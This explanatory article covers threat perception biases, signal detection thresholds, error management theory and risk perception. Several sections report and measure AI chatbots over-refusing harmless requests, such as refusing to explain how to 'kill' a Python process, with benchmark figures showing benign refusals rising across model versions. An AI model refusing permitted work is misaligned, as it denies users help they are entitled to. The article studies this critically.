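# Threat Perception Biases and the Costs of Over-Refusal and Over-Restriction

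## What are false alarms and misses, and where should the line between them be drawn?

Threat perception biases are systematic errors in how people judge danger. People give some hazards more weight than the odds justify, and others less. These errors affect other people when those who make them write rules, run agencies or build machines that allow some things and block others. A rule or safety measure is an over-restriction when the losses it causes exceed the harm it prevents. Over-refusal is a narrower term for when an AI system declines, or doesn't fully help with, a request that is actually harmless.

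The subject draws on the psychology of risk, the study of regulation and, more recently, tests of AI chatbots, whose refusals researchers can count. Its foundation is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists and doctors later adopted. The theory treats a safety decision as a yes-or-no choice based on ambiguous evidence.

### Four outcomes

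A smoke alarm can make two mistakes: sounding when there is no fire (a false alarm) and staying silent when there is one (a miss). No setting prevents both, because burnt toast and a burning sofa put similar particles into the air. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) point out in *The evolution of error* that manufacturers deliberately make alarms sensitive enough to go off for toast because a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

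An AI system faces the same problem with words. Programmers say they "kill" a process when they stop a running program, and a chatbot that reacts to the verb may refuse to explain how to do it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones as contrasts. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

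| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The system acts** | Hit: the alarm sounds for a fire; the chatbot refuses to help kill a person | False alarm: the alarm sounds for toast; the chatbot refuses to help stop a program |
| **The system does not act** | Miss: the alarm stays silent in a fire; the chatbot helps with the killing | Correct pass: nobody hears anything; the programmer gets an answer |

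Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. An alarm without a battery never gives a false alarm, and a model that refuses every request never misses a harmful one, though Röttger and colleagues remark that such a model is perfectly harmless and completely useless. Avoiding both errors is hard because harmless and harmful cases can look the same. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 on the scale and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any cutoff a doctor picks between 10 and 40 will misclassify somebody. This cutoff is called the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a person, rule or system acts.

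### The rule for setting a threshold

Suppose a case is dangerous with probability p. Let C_FA stand for the loss from blocking a harmless case instead of allowing it, and C_M for the loss from allowing a dangerous case instead of blocking it. Blocking then carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FA, since it is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Allowing carries an expected loss of p × C_M. Blocking is the better choice when

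p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived this threshold for machine classifiers. Medicine uses the same threshold in different notation, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces to Pauker and Kassirer. Under their rule, a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

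The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 999 times worse, it drops to 0.1%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* applies the rule in reverse: a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect judging an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A rare but terrible harm can justify a low threshold because even a small chance of it carries a large expected loss. A precaution that does little harm can therefore be unnecessary nearly every time and still be worth taking. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies similar arithmetic to evolved defences such as panic.

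It follows that a person can sensibly act against a danger while believing it is probably not there. Elkan's example is a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustrative figures, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus the 2% it would have earned, while approving a fraud costs it the whole sum plus the $20 that catching the fraud was worth. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4%, and a $50 payment when it is above about 23%. The threshold differs sixfold even though the bank and its customers are the same, so no single threshold would be right for both payments.

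The rule is simple, but people often use the wrong numbers in it. Elkan found a published set of loan costs in which turning an applicant away cost 1 if the applicant would have repaid and 0 if not, although the bank would have the same amount of cash either way. All the costs should be measured from the same baseline. People make a similar mistake with a safety rule when they count the harm it stopped but count zero harm to the people it turned away, on the grounds that nothing happened to them.

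Caution can also be counted twice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer-security alerts to escalate, then adds a rule that uncertain alerts should be escalated even if they fall slightly below the threshold. Because the threshold already accounts for the harm of a miss, the added rule counts that harm again unless the probabilities are unreliable.

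Doctors have made little use of the medical version. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They think part of the gap comes from misapplying the model, for example by counting the same bad outcome in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. They attribute another part to ignoring how patients weigh benefits against harms. So a practitioner whose habits differ from the formula is not necessarily wrong.

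### A very good filter for a very rare harm

The p in the rule is the probability that a case is dangerous given the evidence, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,098 blocks are correct.

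Before screening, the odds against a request being harmful were 9,999 to 1. The filter is 99 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, so a flag cuts those odds by a factor of 99, to 101 to 1. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but the flagged request is still almost certainly harmless.

Compared with having no filter, this one is worth running only if preventing one harm matters more than avoiding 101 false blocks. Most people would readily accept that many false blocks to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude limerick. And 101 is the minimum, because some of the blocked harmful requests may not have led to any damage. If only one in ten would have, the filter makes 1,010 false blocks for each harm it prevents.

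CBS News reported a National Research Council estimate of what would happen if 10,000 workers, 10 of them spies, took a lie-detector test. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 workers who were not spies, or about 200 for each spy caught.

A detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate can stay the same when the base rate changes, but the share of its alarms that are correct does change. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) demonstrates this with 500,000 simulated diagnostic tables. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, half of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

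### Moving the threshold, or discriminating better

One way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold for acting, which always produces more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for mammography. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they catch 80% of cancers and give false alarms to 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95% and 50%.

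If a clinic with those rates examines 2,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and causes 570 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer. Yet over the whole programme the ratio is only ten to one, with 950 false alarms for 95 cancers. Someone who would accept 20 false alarms to find one cancer might approve the lower threshold based on that average, when by their own values the clinic should have stayed at 5%. The comparison with no filter in the example of the million requests favours the filter in the same way, because a safety measure can be much better than nothing and still have its threshold set too low.

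The other way is to improve discrimination, which is how well the detector separates dangerous from harmless cases at any threshold. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms as usual, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With false alarms held at 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. With hits held at 67%, false alarms fell from 20% to 8%. For 1,000 referred patients, 32% of them with cancer, that means either 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues add that a less invasive biopsy had since made false alarms less serious, so doctors had probably lowered their thresholds and the gain might now be smaller.

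Signal detection theory puts a separate number on each of these things:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance along the bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to act. Between the two mammography settings, d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, while c falls from 0 to −0.82, so the radiologists became readier to act but no better at discriminating.

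Much the same happens when developers tell an AI model to be careful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models fixed sets of questions and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discrimination did vary with the model used.

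The evidence is weaker for the three frontier models, which answered only 28 to 30 questions each. The labels also came from an AI judge, which agreed with a human checker on 72 of 105 responses. Still, every model's result points in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to labelling noise.

### Youden's J

Youden's J, a simpler score that is common in medicine and has begun to appear in AI testing, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that acts at random or always acts scores 0. Because always acting scores 0, J is far better than the refusal rate alone, which a model could maximize by refusing everything.

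*RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research questions, gives J values of 0.671, 0.667 and 0.234 for versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The fall is due entirely to more refusals of benign questions. The calculation counts refusals of dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, as hits, but it is debatable whether refusing them is always correct.

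A more basic weakness of J is that it depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. The two mammography settings score 0.60 and 0.45 despite having almost the same d′. Choosing the threshold with the highest J also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows is fixed by the base rate. Where a quarter of patients are ill, a miss counts as three times as bad as a false alarm. Where 100 requests in a million are harmful, it counts as 9,999 times as bad, whether or not anyone agrees with that weighting. The imaginary filter has an excellent J of 0.98, but the company can't use that figure to decide whether 101 false blocks per harmful request is acceptable.

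### When false alarms are evidence of bias

A high false-alarm rate therefore does not prove bias by itself. The danger may be rare, the detector may be crude, or a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. Bias means that the threshold is out of line with the actual probabilities and the consequences of each kind of error, so showing bias requires some estimate of both.

The misalignment can come from a person's beliefs or from their policy for acting on them. Johnson and colleagues distinguish a biased belief from a "cautious-action policy" using the example of crossing a road. One pedestrian knows the road is probably empty but looks carefully because being hit would be terrible. Another looks carefully because they overestimate the chance that a car is coming. The two look identical to an observer. Better traffic figures should correct the second pedestrian, but the first already accepts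 the figures and could be wrong only about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

By the same reasoning, over-refusal and over-restriction are different. Each of the 9,999 false blocks is an over-refusal, but the filter as a whole is an over-restriction only if preventing one harm is worth less than avoiding 101 false blocks. A filter with ten false blocks a year could also be an over-restriction if it prevented only trivial harms.

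Deciding such a case for a real AI system means counting both false alarms and misses. False alarms are much easier to count, because the count of misses depends a good deal on who is judging. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two AI judges from different developers score the same models. Their scores for over-refusal correlated at 0.990. For harmful compliance, where a model gives help it should have refused, the correlation on borderline answers was 0.356, partly because researchers have no agreed definition of harmful compliance.

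## Why would human minds lean towards false alarms?

Animals faced the trade-off between false alarms and misses long before people built smoke alarms and chatbots. An animal that hears a rustle has to run or stay before it knows what made the noise. Running wastes a little energy if the noise was only wind, but staying can be fatal if it was a lion. Animals that ran somewhat too often should therefore have left more descendants than animals that ran too seldom.

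### The smoke detector principle

Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, calls this the smoke detector principle. He applies it to panic, pain, fever, cough and vomiting, which mostly stay inactive until something triggers them. In his simplest example, an animal loses 100 calories by running away and 10,000 in a lion attack. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The threshold formula gives the same answer, since the animal loses 9,900 more calories in a miss than it would have by running.

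Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from a roar, and a roar is rarely a false alarm. The share for all noises together depends on how common lions are and how different they sound from mice. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), works through four cases, with d′ as the measure of discrimination:

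| Cost of an attack relative to fleeing | Share of noises that mean danger | d′ | Harmless noises that trigger flight | Share of all flights that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 | 21% | 65% |

In the third case, the animal has the best possible threshold and still flees for nothing almost nine times in ten. In return, it fails to flee from only 0.04% of real dangers. A calmer animal with the same hearing would do worse in the long run, even though this one would probably seem neurotic to an observer.

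The 21% in the last row is a correction. Nesse's figure of 65% is right only if the share of harmless noises that the animal flees from falls from 91% to about 21%, but he writes that this share would stay the same and that better discrimination therefore helps only a little. Better hearing would spare the animal more than three quarters of its wasted flights while still letting it escape nearly every predator. The smoke detector principle explains why a good system has many false alarms, but it doesn't justify keeping a crude detector when a better one is available.

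The smoke detector principle doesn't justify every minor precaution. Nesse's example is the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. Keeping one parking space empty is a small loss, but the chance that a fire engine will need that hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department, though he doesn't calculate this.

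All these figures are illustrative, and Nesse says he could find no measurements of how real danger cues and harmless ones are distributed. The evidence from medicine is indirect. Doctors routinely suppress fever, cough and pain with drugs, usually without harming patients, as one would expect if most of these responses are unnecessary when they occur. But suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia, and doctors should not give antidiarrhoeal drugs for *Shigella*, a bacterial gut infection.

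### Error management theory

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss extended this reasoning from bodily defences to judgements in what they called error management theory. They argued that if one kind of error did more damage than the other over many generations, natural selection should have favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often.

Haselton and Nettle model this mathematically in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). In their example, nine out of ten snake-like objects are sticks, and moving away does an animal 1 unit of harm. If a bite did the same harm, the animal should move away only from objects that are probably snakes. If a bite does 50 units of harm, it should move away even from an object that is nearly 50 times as likely to be a stick.

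Some of the best evidence for a lean towards false alarms comes from hearing. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, the psychologist John Neuhoff found that people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. Preparing too early for an approaching object usually does less harm than preparing too late.

The theory also predicts that people will be too hopeful when a failed attempt does little harm and a missed opportunity does a lot. Haselton and Buss argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest for this reason, while women underestimate men's willingness to commit because being left alone with a child was so harmful. Johnson and colleagues extend the argument to overconfidence, describing a model in which overrating one's own strength is an advantage if the prize is large enough compared with the harm from a fight. Haselton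 and Nettle use the term "paranoid optimist" for someone who is too fearful of hazards and too hopeful about gambles with little to lose.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody can measure how much each error harmed our ancestors. In Haselton and Nettle's model of courtship, a woman should demand strong evidence of commitment if being deserted is six times as harmful to her as missing a partner. If missing a partner is six times as harmful instead, the same equation predicts trust. Because the theory can explain both fear and hope, researchers need to estimate these harms before they look at the behaviour.

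Fox (2024) argues in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* that people learn many of these biases from their circumstances. He points to studies in which women past menopause, and women who especially wanted a committed relationship, did not show the usual doubt about men's intentions. This is consistent with learning, but an inherited rule that adjusts to a person's situation could produce the same pattern. Fox accepts that people may inherit biases in perception, such as the one for approaching sounds, and in gut reactions such as disgust.

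### Does caution need a false belief?

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, raise a more basic objection. They imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. Rejection bothers him so little that he will approach a woman if there is even a 1% chance she is interested. If he knows that exactly 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and fail 98% of the time. He behaves as if he greatly overestimates his chances, even though his beliefs are accurate.

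A pedestrian who looks carefully before crossing a road that is probably empty needs only a low threshold for taking precautions. McKay and Efferson point out that if error management theory is only about low thresholds, it adds nothing to the ordinary theory of expected costs. To add something new, it would have to include the idea that natural selection favoured false beliefs about how likely the danger is.

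Evolution should favor accurate beliefs over false ones. The best way to deal with an approaching object is to estimate correctly when it will arrive and then decide to move early. Someone who instead believes it will arrive sooner gets the same protection, but their estimate is wrong for every other purpose. McKay and Efferson conclude that a false belief could be useful only if something prevented people from forming accurate ones.

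Johnson and colleagues think that limits on the brain and on evolution kept natural selection from producing accurate beliefs about danger. Tracking the probability and harm of every danger takes brainpower and time, and a built-in exaggeration may take less of both. It may also have been easier to evolve from what was already there, since natural selection can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one. McKay and Efferson allow for such limits, but they note that evolutionary psychologists usually describe the mind as a set of specialised modules. If the modules are independent, it is harder to see what would stop selection from perfecting each one. The argument about limits shows how a biased belief could have evolved, but experiments have to test whether one did.

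Since both explanations predict careful behaviour, an experimenter has to create a situation in which they predict different choices. One way is to make both errors equally costly, so that people have no reason to lean either way, and see whether they still do. This can still fail to separate the explanations, as in a study McKay and Efferson discuss, where people expected streaks in a random sequence and were paid equally for every correct guess. No guess was better than any other, so even people who knew the sequence was random might have bet on streaks, because it cost them nothing. A sequence that alternated more often than chance would be a better test, because anyone who kept betting on streaks would lose money.

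Another way to test for an evolved bias is to add something that should trigger it but doesn't affect the payoffs. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) did this with 670 people in Zurich in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. In each round, a die set a hidden colour, red with probability one third and blue with probability two thirds. Each player received a private hint that was right 60% of the time and then guessed the colour. People guessed red 16.9% of the time when both errors cost the same, and 58.8% of the time when the cost of wrongly guessing blue was doubled, although red was no more likely.

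Some groups of players read "We will punish you" instead of being told that their income would fall if they guessed wrongly in the red state. The new wording was meant to trigger a supposed tendency to suspect hidden agents, but it had no detectable effect. It may have been too mild, as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge, and guessing a coloured state is unlike facing a predator. Still, making one error cost only twice as much as the other more than tripled the cautious choices, even though the odds stayed the same. Much behaviour that looks like exaggerated fear could therefore be an ordinary response to errors with unequal consequences.

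### Do people believe warnings more readily than good news?

People learn about most dangers from other people, so they also need a threshold for believing what they hear. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that this threshold should be lower for warnings, because ignoring a true warning can kill, while heeding a false one usually leads only to an unnecessary precaution. They see no such general imbalance for good news.

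To test this, they wrote ten facts in two ways each. One version stressed a hazard, for example by giving the percentage of people harmed by an activity, and the other stressed the benefit to everyone else. Each participant saw one version of each fact, mixed with six unrelated statements, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 202 unpaid American volunteers, the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In a second study with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation, and neither depended on any single statement.

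The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had already found the same pattern in several German samples using a similar method. Fessler and colleagues learned of his work only after running their own studies, so the basic result has independent support.

The meaning of this gap is less clear. Rating a sentence has no practical consequences, so the gap looks more like a difference in belief than a cautious policy. But both versions reported the same facts, so the mistake may have been doubting the good news too much rather than believing the warnings. Fessler and colleagues also point out that a speaker who chooses to mention the harm is giving a warning, and listeners may reasonably treat that choice as information.

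People who saw the world as more dangerous showed a slightly larger gap, but the link was very weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08). Causation could also run in either direction, since believing many warnings may make the world seem dangerous.

Fessler and colleagues then looked for signs of the bias in culture. Seven coders read 220 urban legends and identified hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from a sample of 60 cultures, hazards were about one and a half times as common as benefits. These counts fit the theory, but they don't show that belief is the cause, because people may remember frightening stories better or enjoy retelling them more, whether or not they believe them.

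### Do people see more threats as threats become rarer?

People's threshold for calling something a threat may also shift when threats become rarer. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of faces, ranging from threatening to harmless, and asked them to judge whether each was threatening. As the experimenters showed fewer threatening faces, people began to call neutral faces threatening. Similar shifts occurred when people sorted blue dots from purple ones and unethical research proposals from acceptable ones. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

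If people judge danger in general like this, making life safer may not make it feel safer, because milder cases will replace the ones that disappeared. But a larger body of research on rare targets suggests the opposite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans or tumours in medical images. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one. Their threshold shifted by a standardised 1.8, which is very large, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

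The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller than 1.8, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

Feedback explains part of the conflict. People who are told after each answer whether they were right soon learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct, and they become reluctant to report a threat. Without feedback, people may notice that they hardly ever say "threat" and suspect that they are being too strict. Caruso and colleagues describe a sorting experiment in which people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. In visual search, people become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, even without feedback, but the effect is smaller.

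Studies of the widening effect in more realistic tasks have had modest results. Caruso and colleagues report that it was weak for skin lesions and did not reliably appear for cancerous blood cells or road hazards. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found small effects, with participants starting to count milder symptoms as mental illness when clear ones became rarer. So the effect seems real when people sort ambiguous items without being told the correct answers, but these experiments don't establish that whole societies broaden their idea of danger as life gets safer.

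Feedback about misses can also push people towards false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report a mammogram screening experiment in which people who received exaggerated feedback about the cancers they had missed became too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. This is the reverse of the usual pattern. People who hear mainly about their misses in other work might also become too ready to raise an alarm.

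### The mismatch argument

A threshold that evolved in one environment may be wrong in another. Nesse's third case can illustrate this mismatch argument. Suppose the share of noises that mean danger falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. An animal that kept its old threshold would still flee from 91% of harmless noises, but with the best threshold for its new surroundings, it would flee from only 56%.

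Nesse applies the argument to phobias and panic. Many people with a snake phobia live in cities and almost never see a snake, so they don't learn from experience which ones are harmless. A panic attack resembles the body's preparation for escaping a predator, and each attack makes the next one easier to trigger, which would be useful if the predators were real. In a modern city nearly all panic attacks are false alarms, and some sufferers stop leaving home.

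These examples fit the argument but don't prove it. If people inherit special alarms for ancient dangers, they should be less likely to overlook a rare snake than a rare rabbit. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024) tested this in two experiments and found no such advantage. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024) found that people also miss serious dangers on the road more often when they are rare. If the mismatch argument were right, people should be poor at detecting the modern danger but not the snake. In support of the argument, Fox cites an experiment in which people perceived approaching spiders as moving faster than balls or ladybirds. This suggests that people perceive threats differently, but showing that ancient threats are special would require a comparison with a modern one, such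 as a car.

Excessive anxiety may also come from a person's own experience rather than the distant past. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* presents a model in which people learn, in the best way available, how dangerous their surroundings are. Some have bad luck early on, start avoiding the danger, and so never find out that it is smaller than they think. Their fear persists even though their minds suit their environment. Nesse notes that a few sessions of exposure to the feared object usually relieve a specific phobia, so the threshold can't be completely fixed.

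The mismatch argument is therefore a reasonable explanation of some phobias, but a much weaker one for fears of things like a chemical or a power station, for which nobody can point to an ancestral equivalent with known consequences. Johnson and colleagues also stress that both the probabilities and the consequences of errors have changed since ancestral times. An old threshold will produce too many false alarms where a danger has become rarer or milder, and too many misses where it has become more common or more deadly.

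## Which risks do people overestimate, and which do they underestimate?

To check whether people's fears match the dangers, researchers need hazards whose true size they know. Causes of death are suitable because governments count the deaths from each cause every year.

### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a guide, they told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives some of the first group's average estimates, based on 39 usable sets of answers.

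| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.7 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 |

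People gave higher estimates for more common causes of death, but their estimates varied less than the true numbers. They overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of about 190 and underestimated deaths from heart disease by a factor of 28. Anyone with only a vague idea of the numbers will guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, so fear isn't needed to explain these errors.

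Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to all the estimates and looked at which causes lay above or below it. The last column shows the result. They call homicide "overestimated" because people guessed about twice as many deaths as they typically did for a cause of that size, even though the guess was still less than half the true number. Lightning counts as underestimated because people's guess, though nearly right, was a third of what they typically guessed for a cause of that size.

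The relative errors are also more trustworthy than the absolute ones. The group given 1,000 electrocution deaths as a starting point made lower estimates for most causes, including 88 deaths from botulism compared with the first group's 379. But its departures from its own curve were almost the same as the first group's (a correlation of 0.91). Both groups thought accidents killed about as many people as all diseases together, although diseases actually killed 15 times as many.

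### Availability

Most of the causes above the curve were sensational, such as tornadoes, floods and murders. Most of those below it were what Lichtenstein and colleagues call "quiet killers", such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. Their main explanation is what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman call availability, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

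News coverage makes some examples much easier to recall. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted 278 reported deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide in 184 days of the local newspaper, although suicide killed more people. The newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. The frequency of newspaper reports about a cause predicted people's departures from the curve better than any other single measure. Personal experience may matter too. A student is more likely to know someone who died in a car crash than someone who died of a stroke, and most people with asthma are alive, so asthma doesn't bring a death to mind.

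Availability can also make people careless. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade, and that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if they haven't seen a recent flood. An availability cascade occurs when news and public alarm keep reinforcing each other.

It is plausible that people overestimate dramatic causes of death because the news covers them more, but the evidence is not conclusive. Lichtenstein and colleagues sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones after seeing the results, and lightning is an exception because it is dramatic but people underestimated it. A correlation with news coverage also can't show which came first, because editors print what already interests their readers.

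Explaining the bias to people did not remove it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group about media coverage and memorable deaths, showed them earlier participants' wrong answers, and asked for better ones. This group improved on 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for a group given no explanation.

### Dread and the unknown

Estimates of deaths explain only part of what people fear. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and a small group of risk experts to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

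The experts' ratings followed annual deaths fairly closely, but the other groups' ratings did not. Ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain this, because these groups feared nuclear power even though they estimated that it caused very few deaths in an ordinary year.

To find out why, the researchers had people rate each hazard on characteristics such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether science understood it. A later survey covered 81 hazards. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, reduced them to two main dimensions. Slovic described them in *Perception of Risk* (1987):

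- Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored very high.
- The unknown covers hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Many chemical technologies scored high.

A dread risk is one that scores high on the first dimension, dread. Slovic found that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Scores on the unknown dimension predicted both much less well.

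The link between dread and demand for regulation is strong partly because Slovic compared group averages, which hide differences between individuals. The link also doesn't prove that dread causes the demand. Someone may call nuclear power dreadful, uncontrollable and in need of regulation simply because they dislike it.

Slovic and others later made that dislike part of the theory. Under the affect heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general feeling about it. If they like a technology, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low. One might expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, since people have little reason to keep using something that is dangerous and useless. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues showed that telling people a technology had large benefits made them rate its risks lower. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a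 2021 replication, again found a strong negative link between judged risks and judged benefits for three technologies.

### Probability neglect

Emotion may also change how much people care about the odds. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty.

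| | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered to pay about $7, or 70 times as much.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, built his theory of probability neglect on this result. He argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. Some people did this when they drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001. Probability neglect differs from availability, which makes people overestimate how likely a danger is. A person who neglects probability may know the right figure and not be moved by it. Sunstein worries mainly that voters who neglect probability will demand rules against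 remote dangers and that governments will supply them.

His own experiment gives only weak support. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplied the average amount by 2.7 when the question described the cancer plainly, and by 1.8 when it described the cancer "eating away" at the organs. The difference was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant. Even the students given the plain description were willing to pay far less than ten times as much to remove ten times the risk.

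Part of what looks like emotional neglect of probability is a general difficulty with small numbers. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Most of them couldn't tell whether one in a million was a lot. This difficulty can't explain the shock result, because anybody can tell 1% from 99%.

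Paying the $7 may be more reasonable than it seems. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a possible shock, and their bodies reacted just as strongly when the shock was unlikely. If waiting is unpleasant whatever the odds, a person who pays to skip the experiment is avoiding anxiety they would certainly feel, whether or not the shock came.

### Has the result held up?

The same 2001 paper reported a companion experiment about hope. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction: 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The 2001 paper's entry in FORRT's replication atlas lists no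 other replication.

That failure weakens the general theory, but it isn't direct evidence about the shock experiment. In a later experiment on imagined shocks, people did not ask for more money to accept a guaranteed shock than a 1% chance of one, which agrees with the original result.

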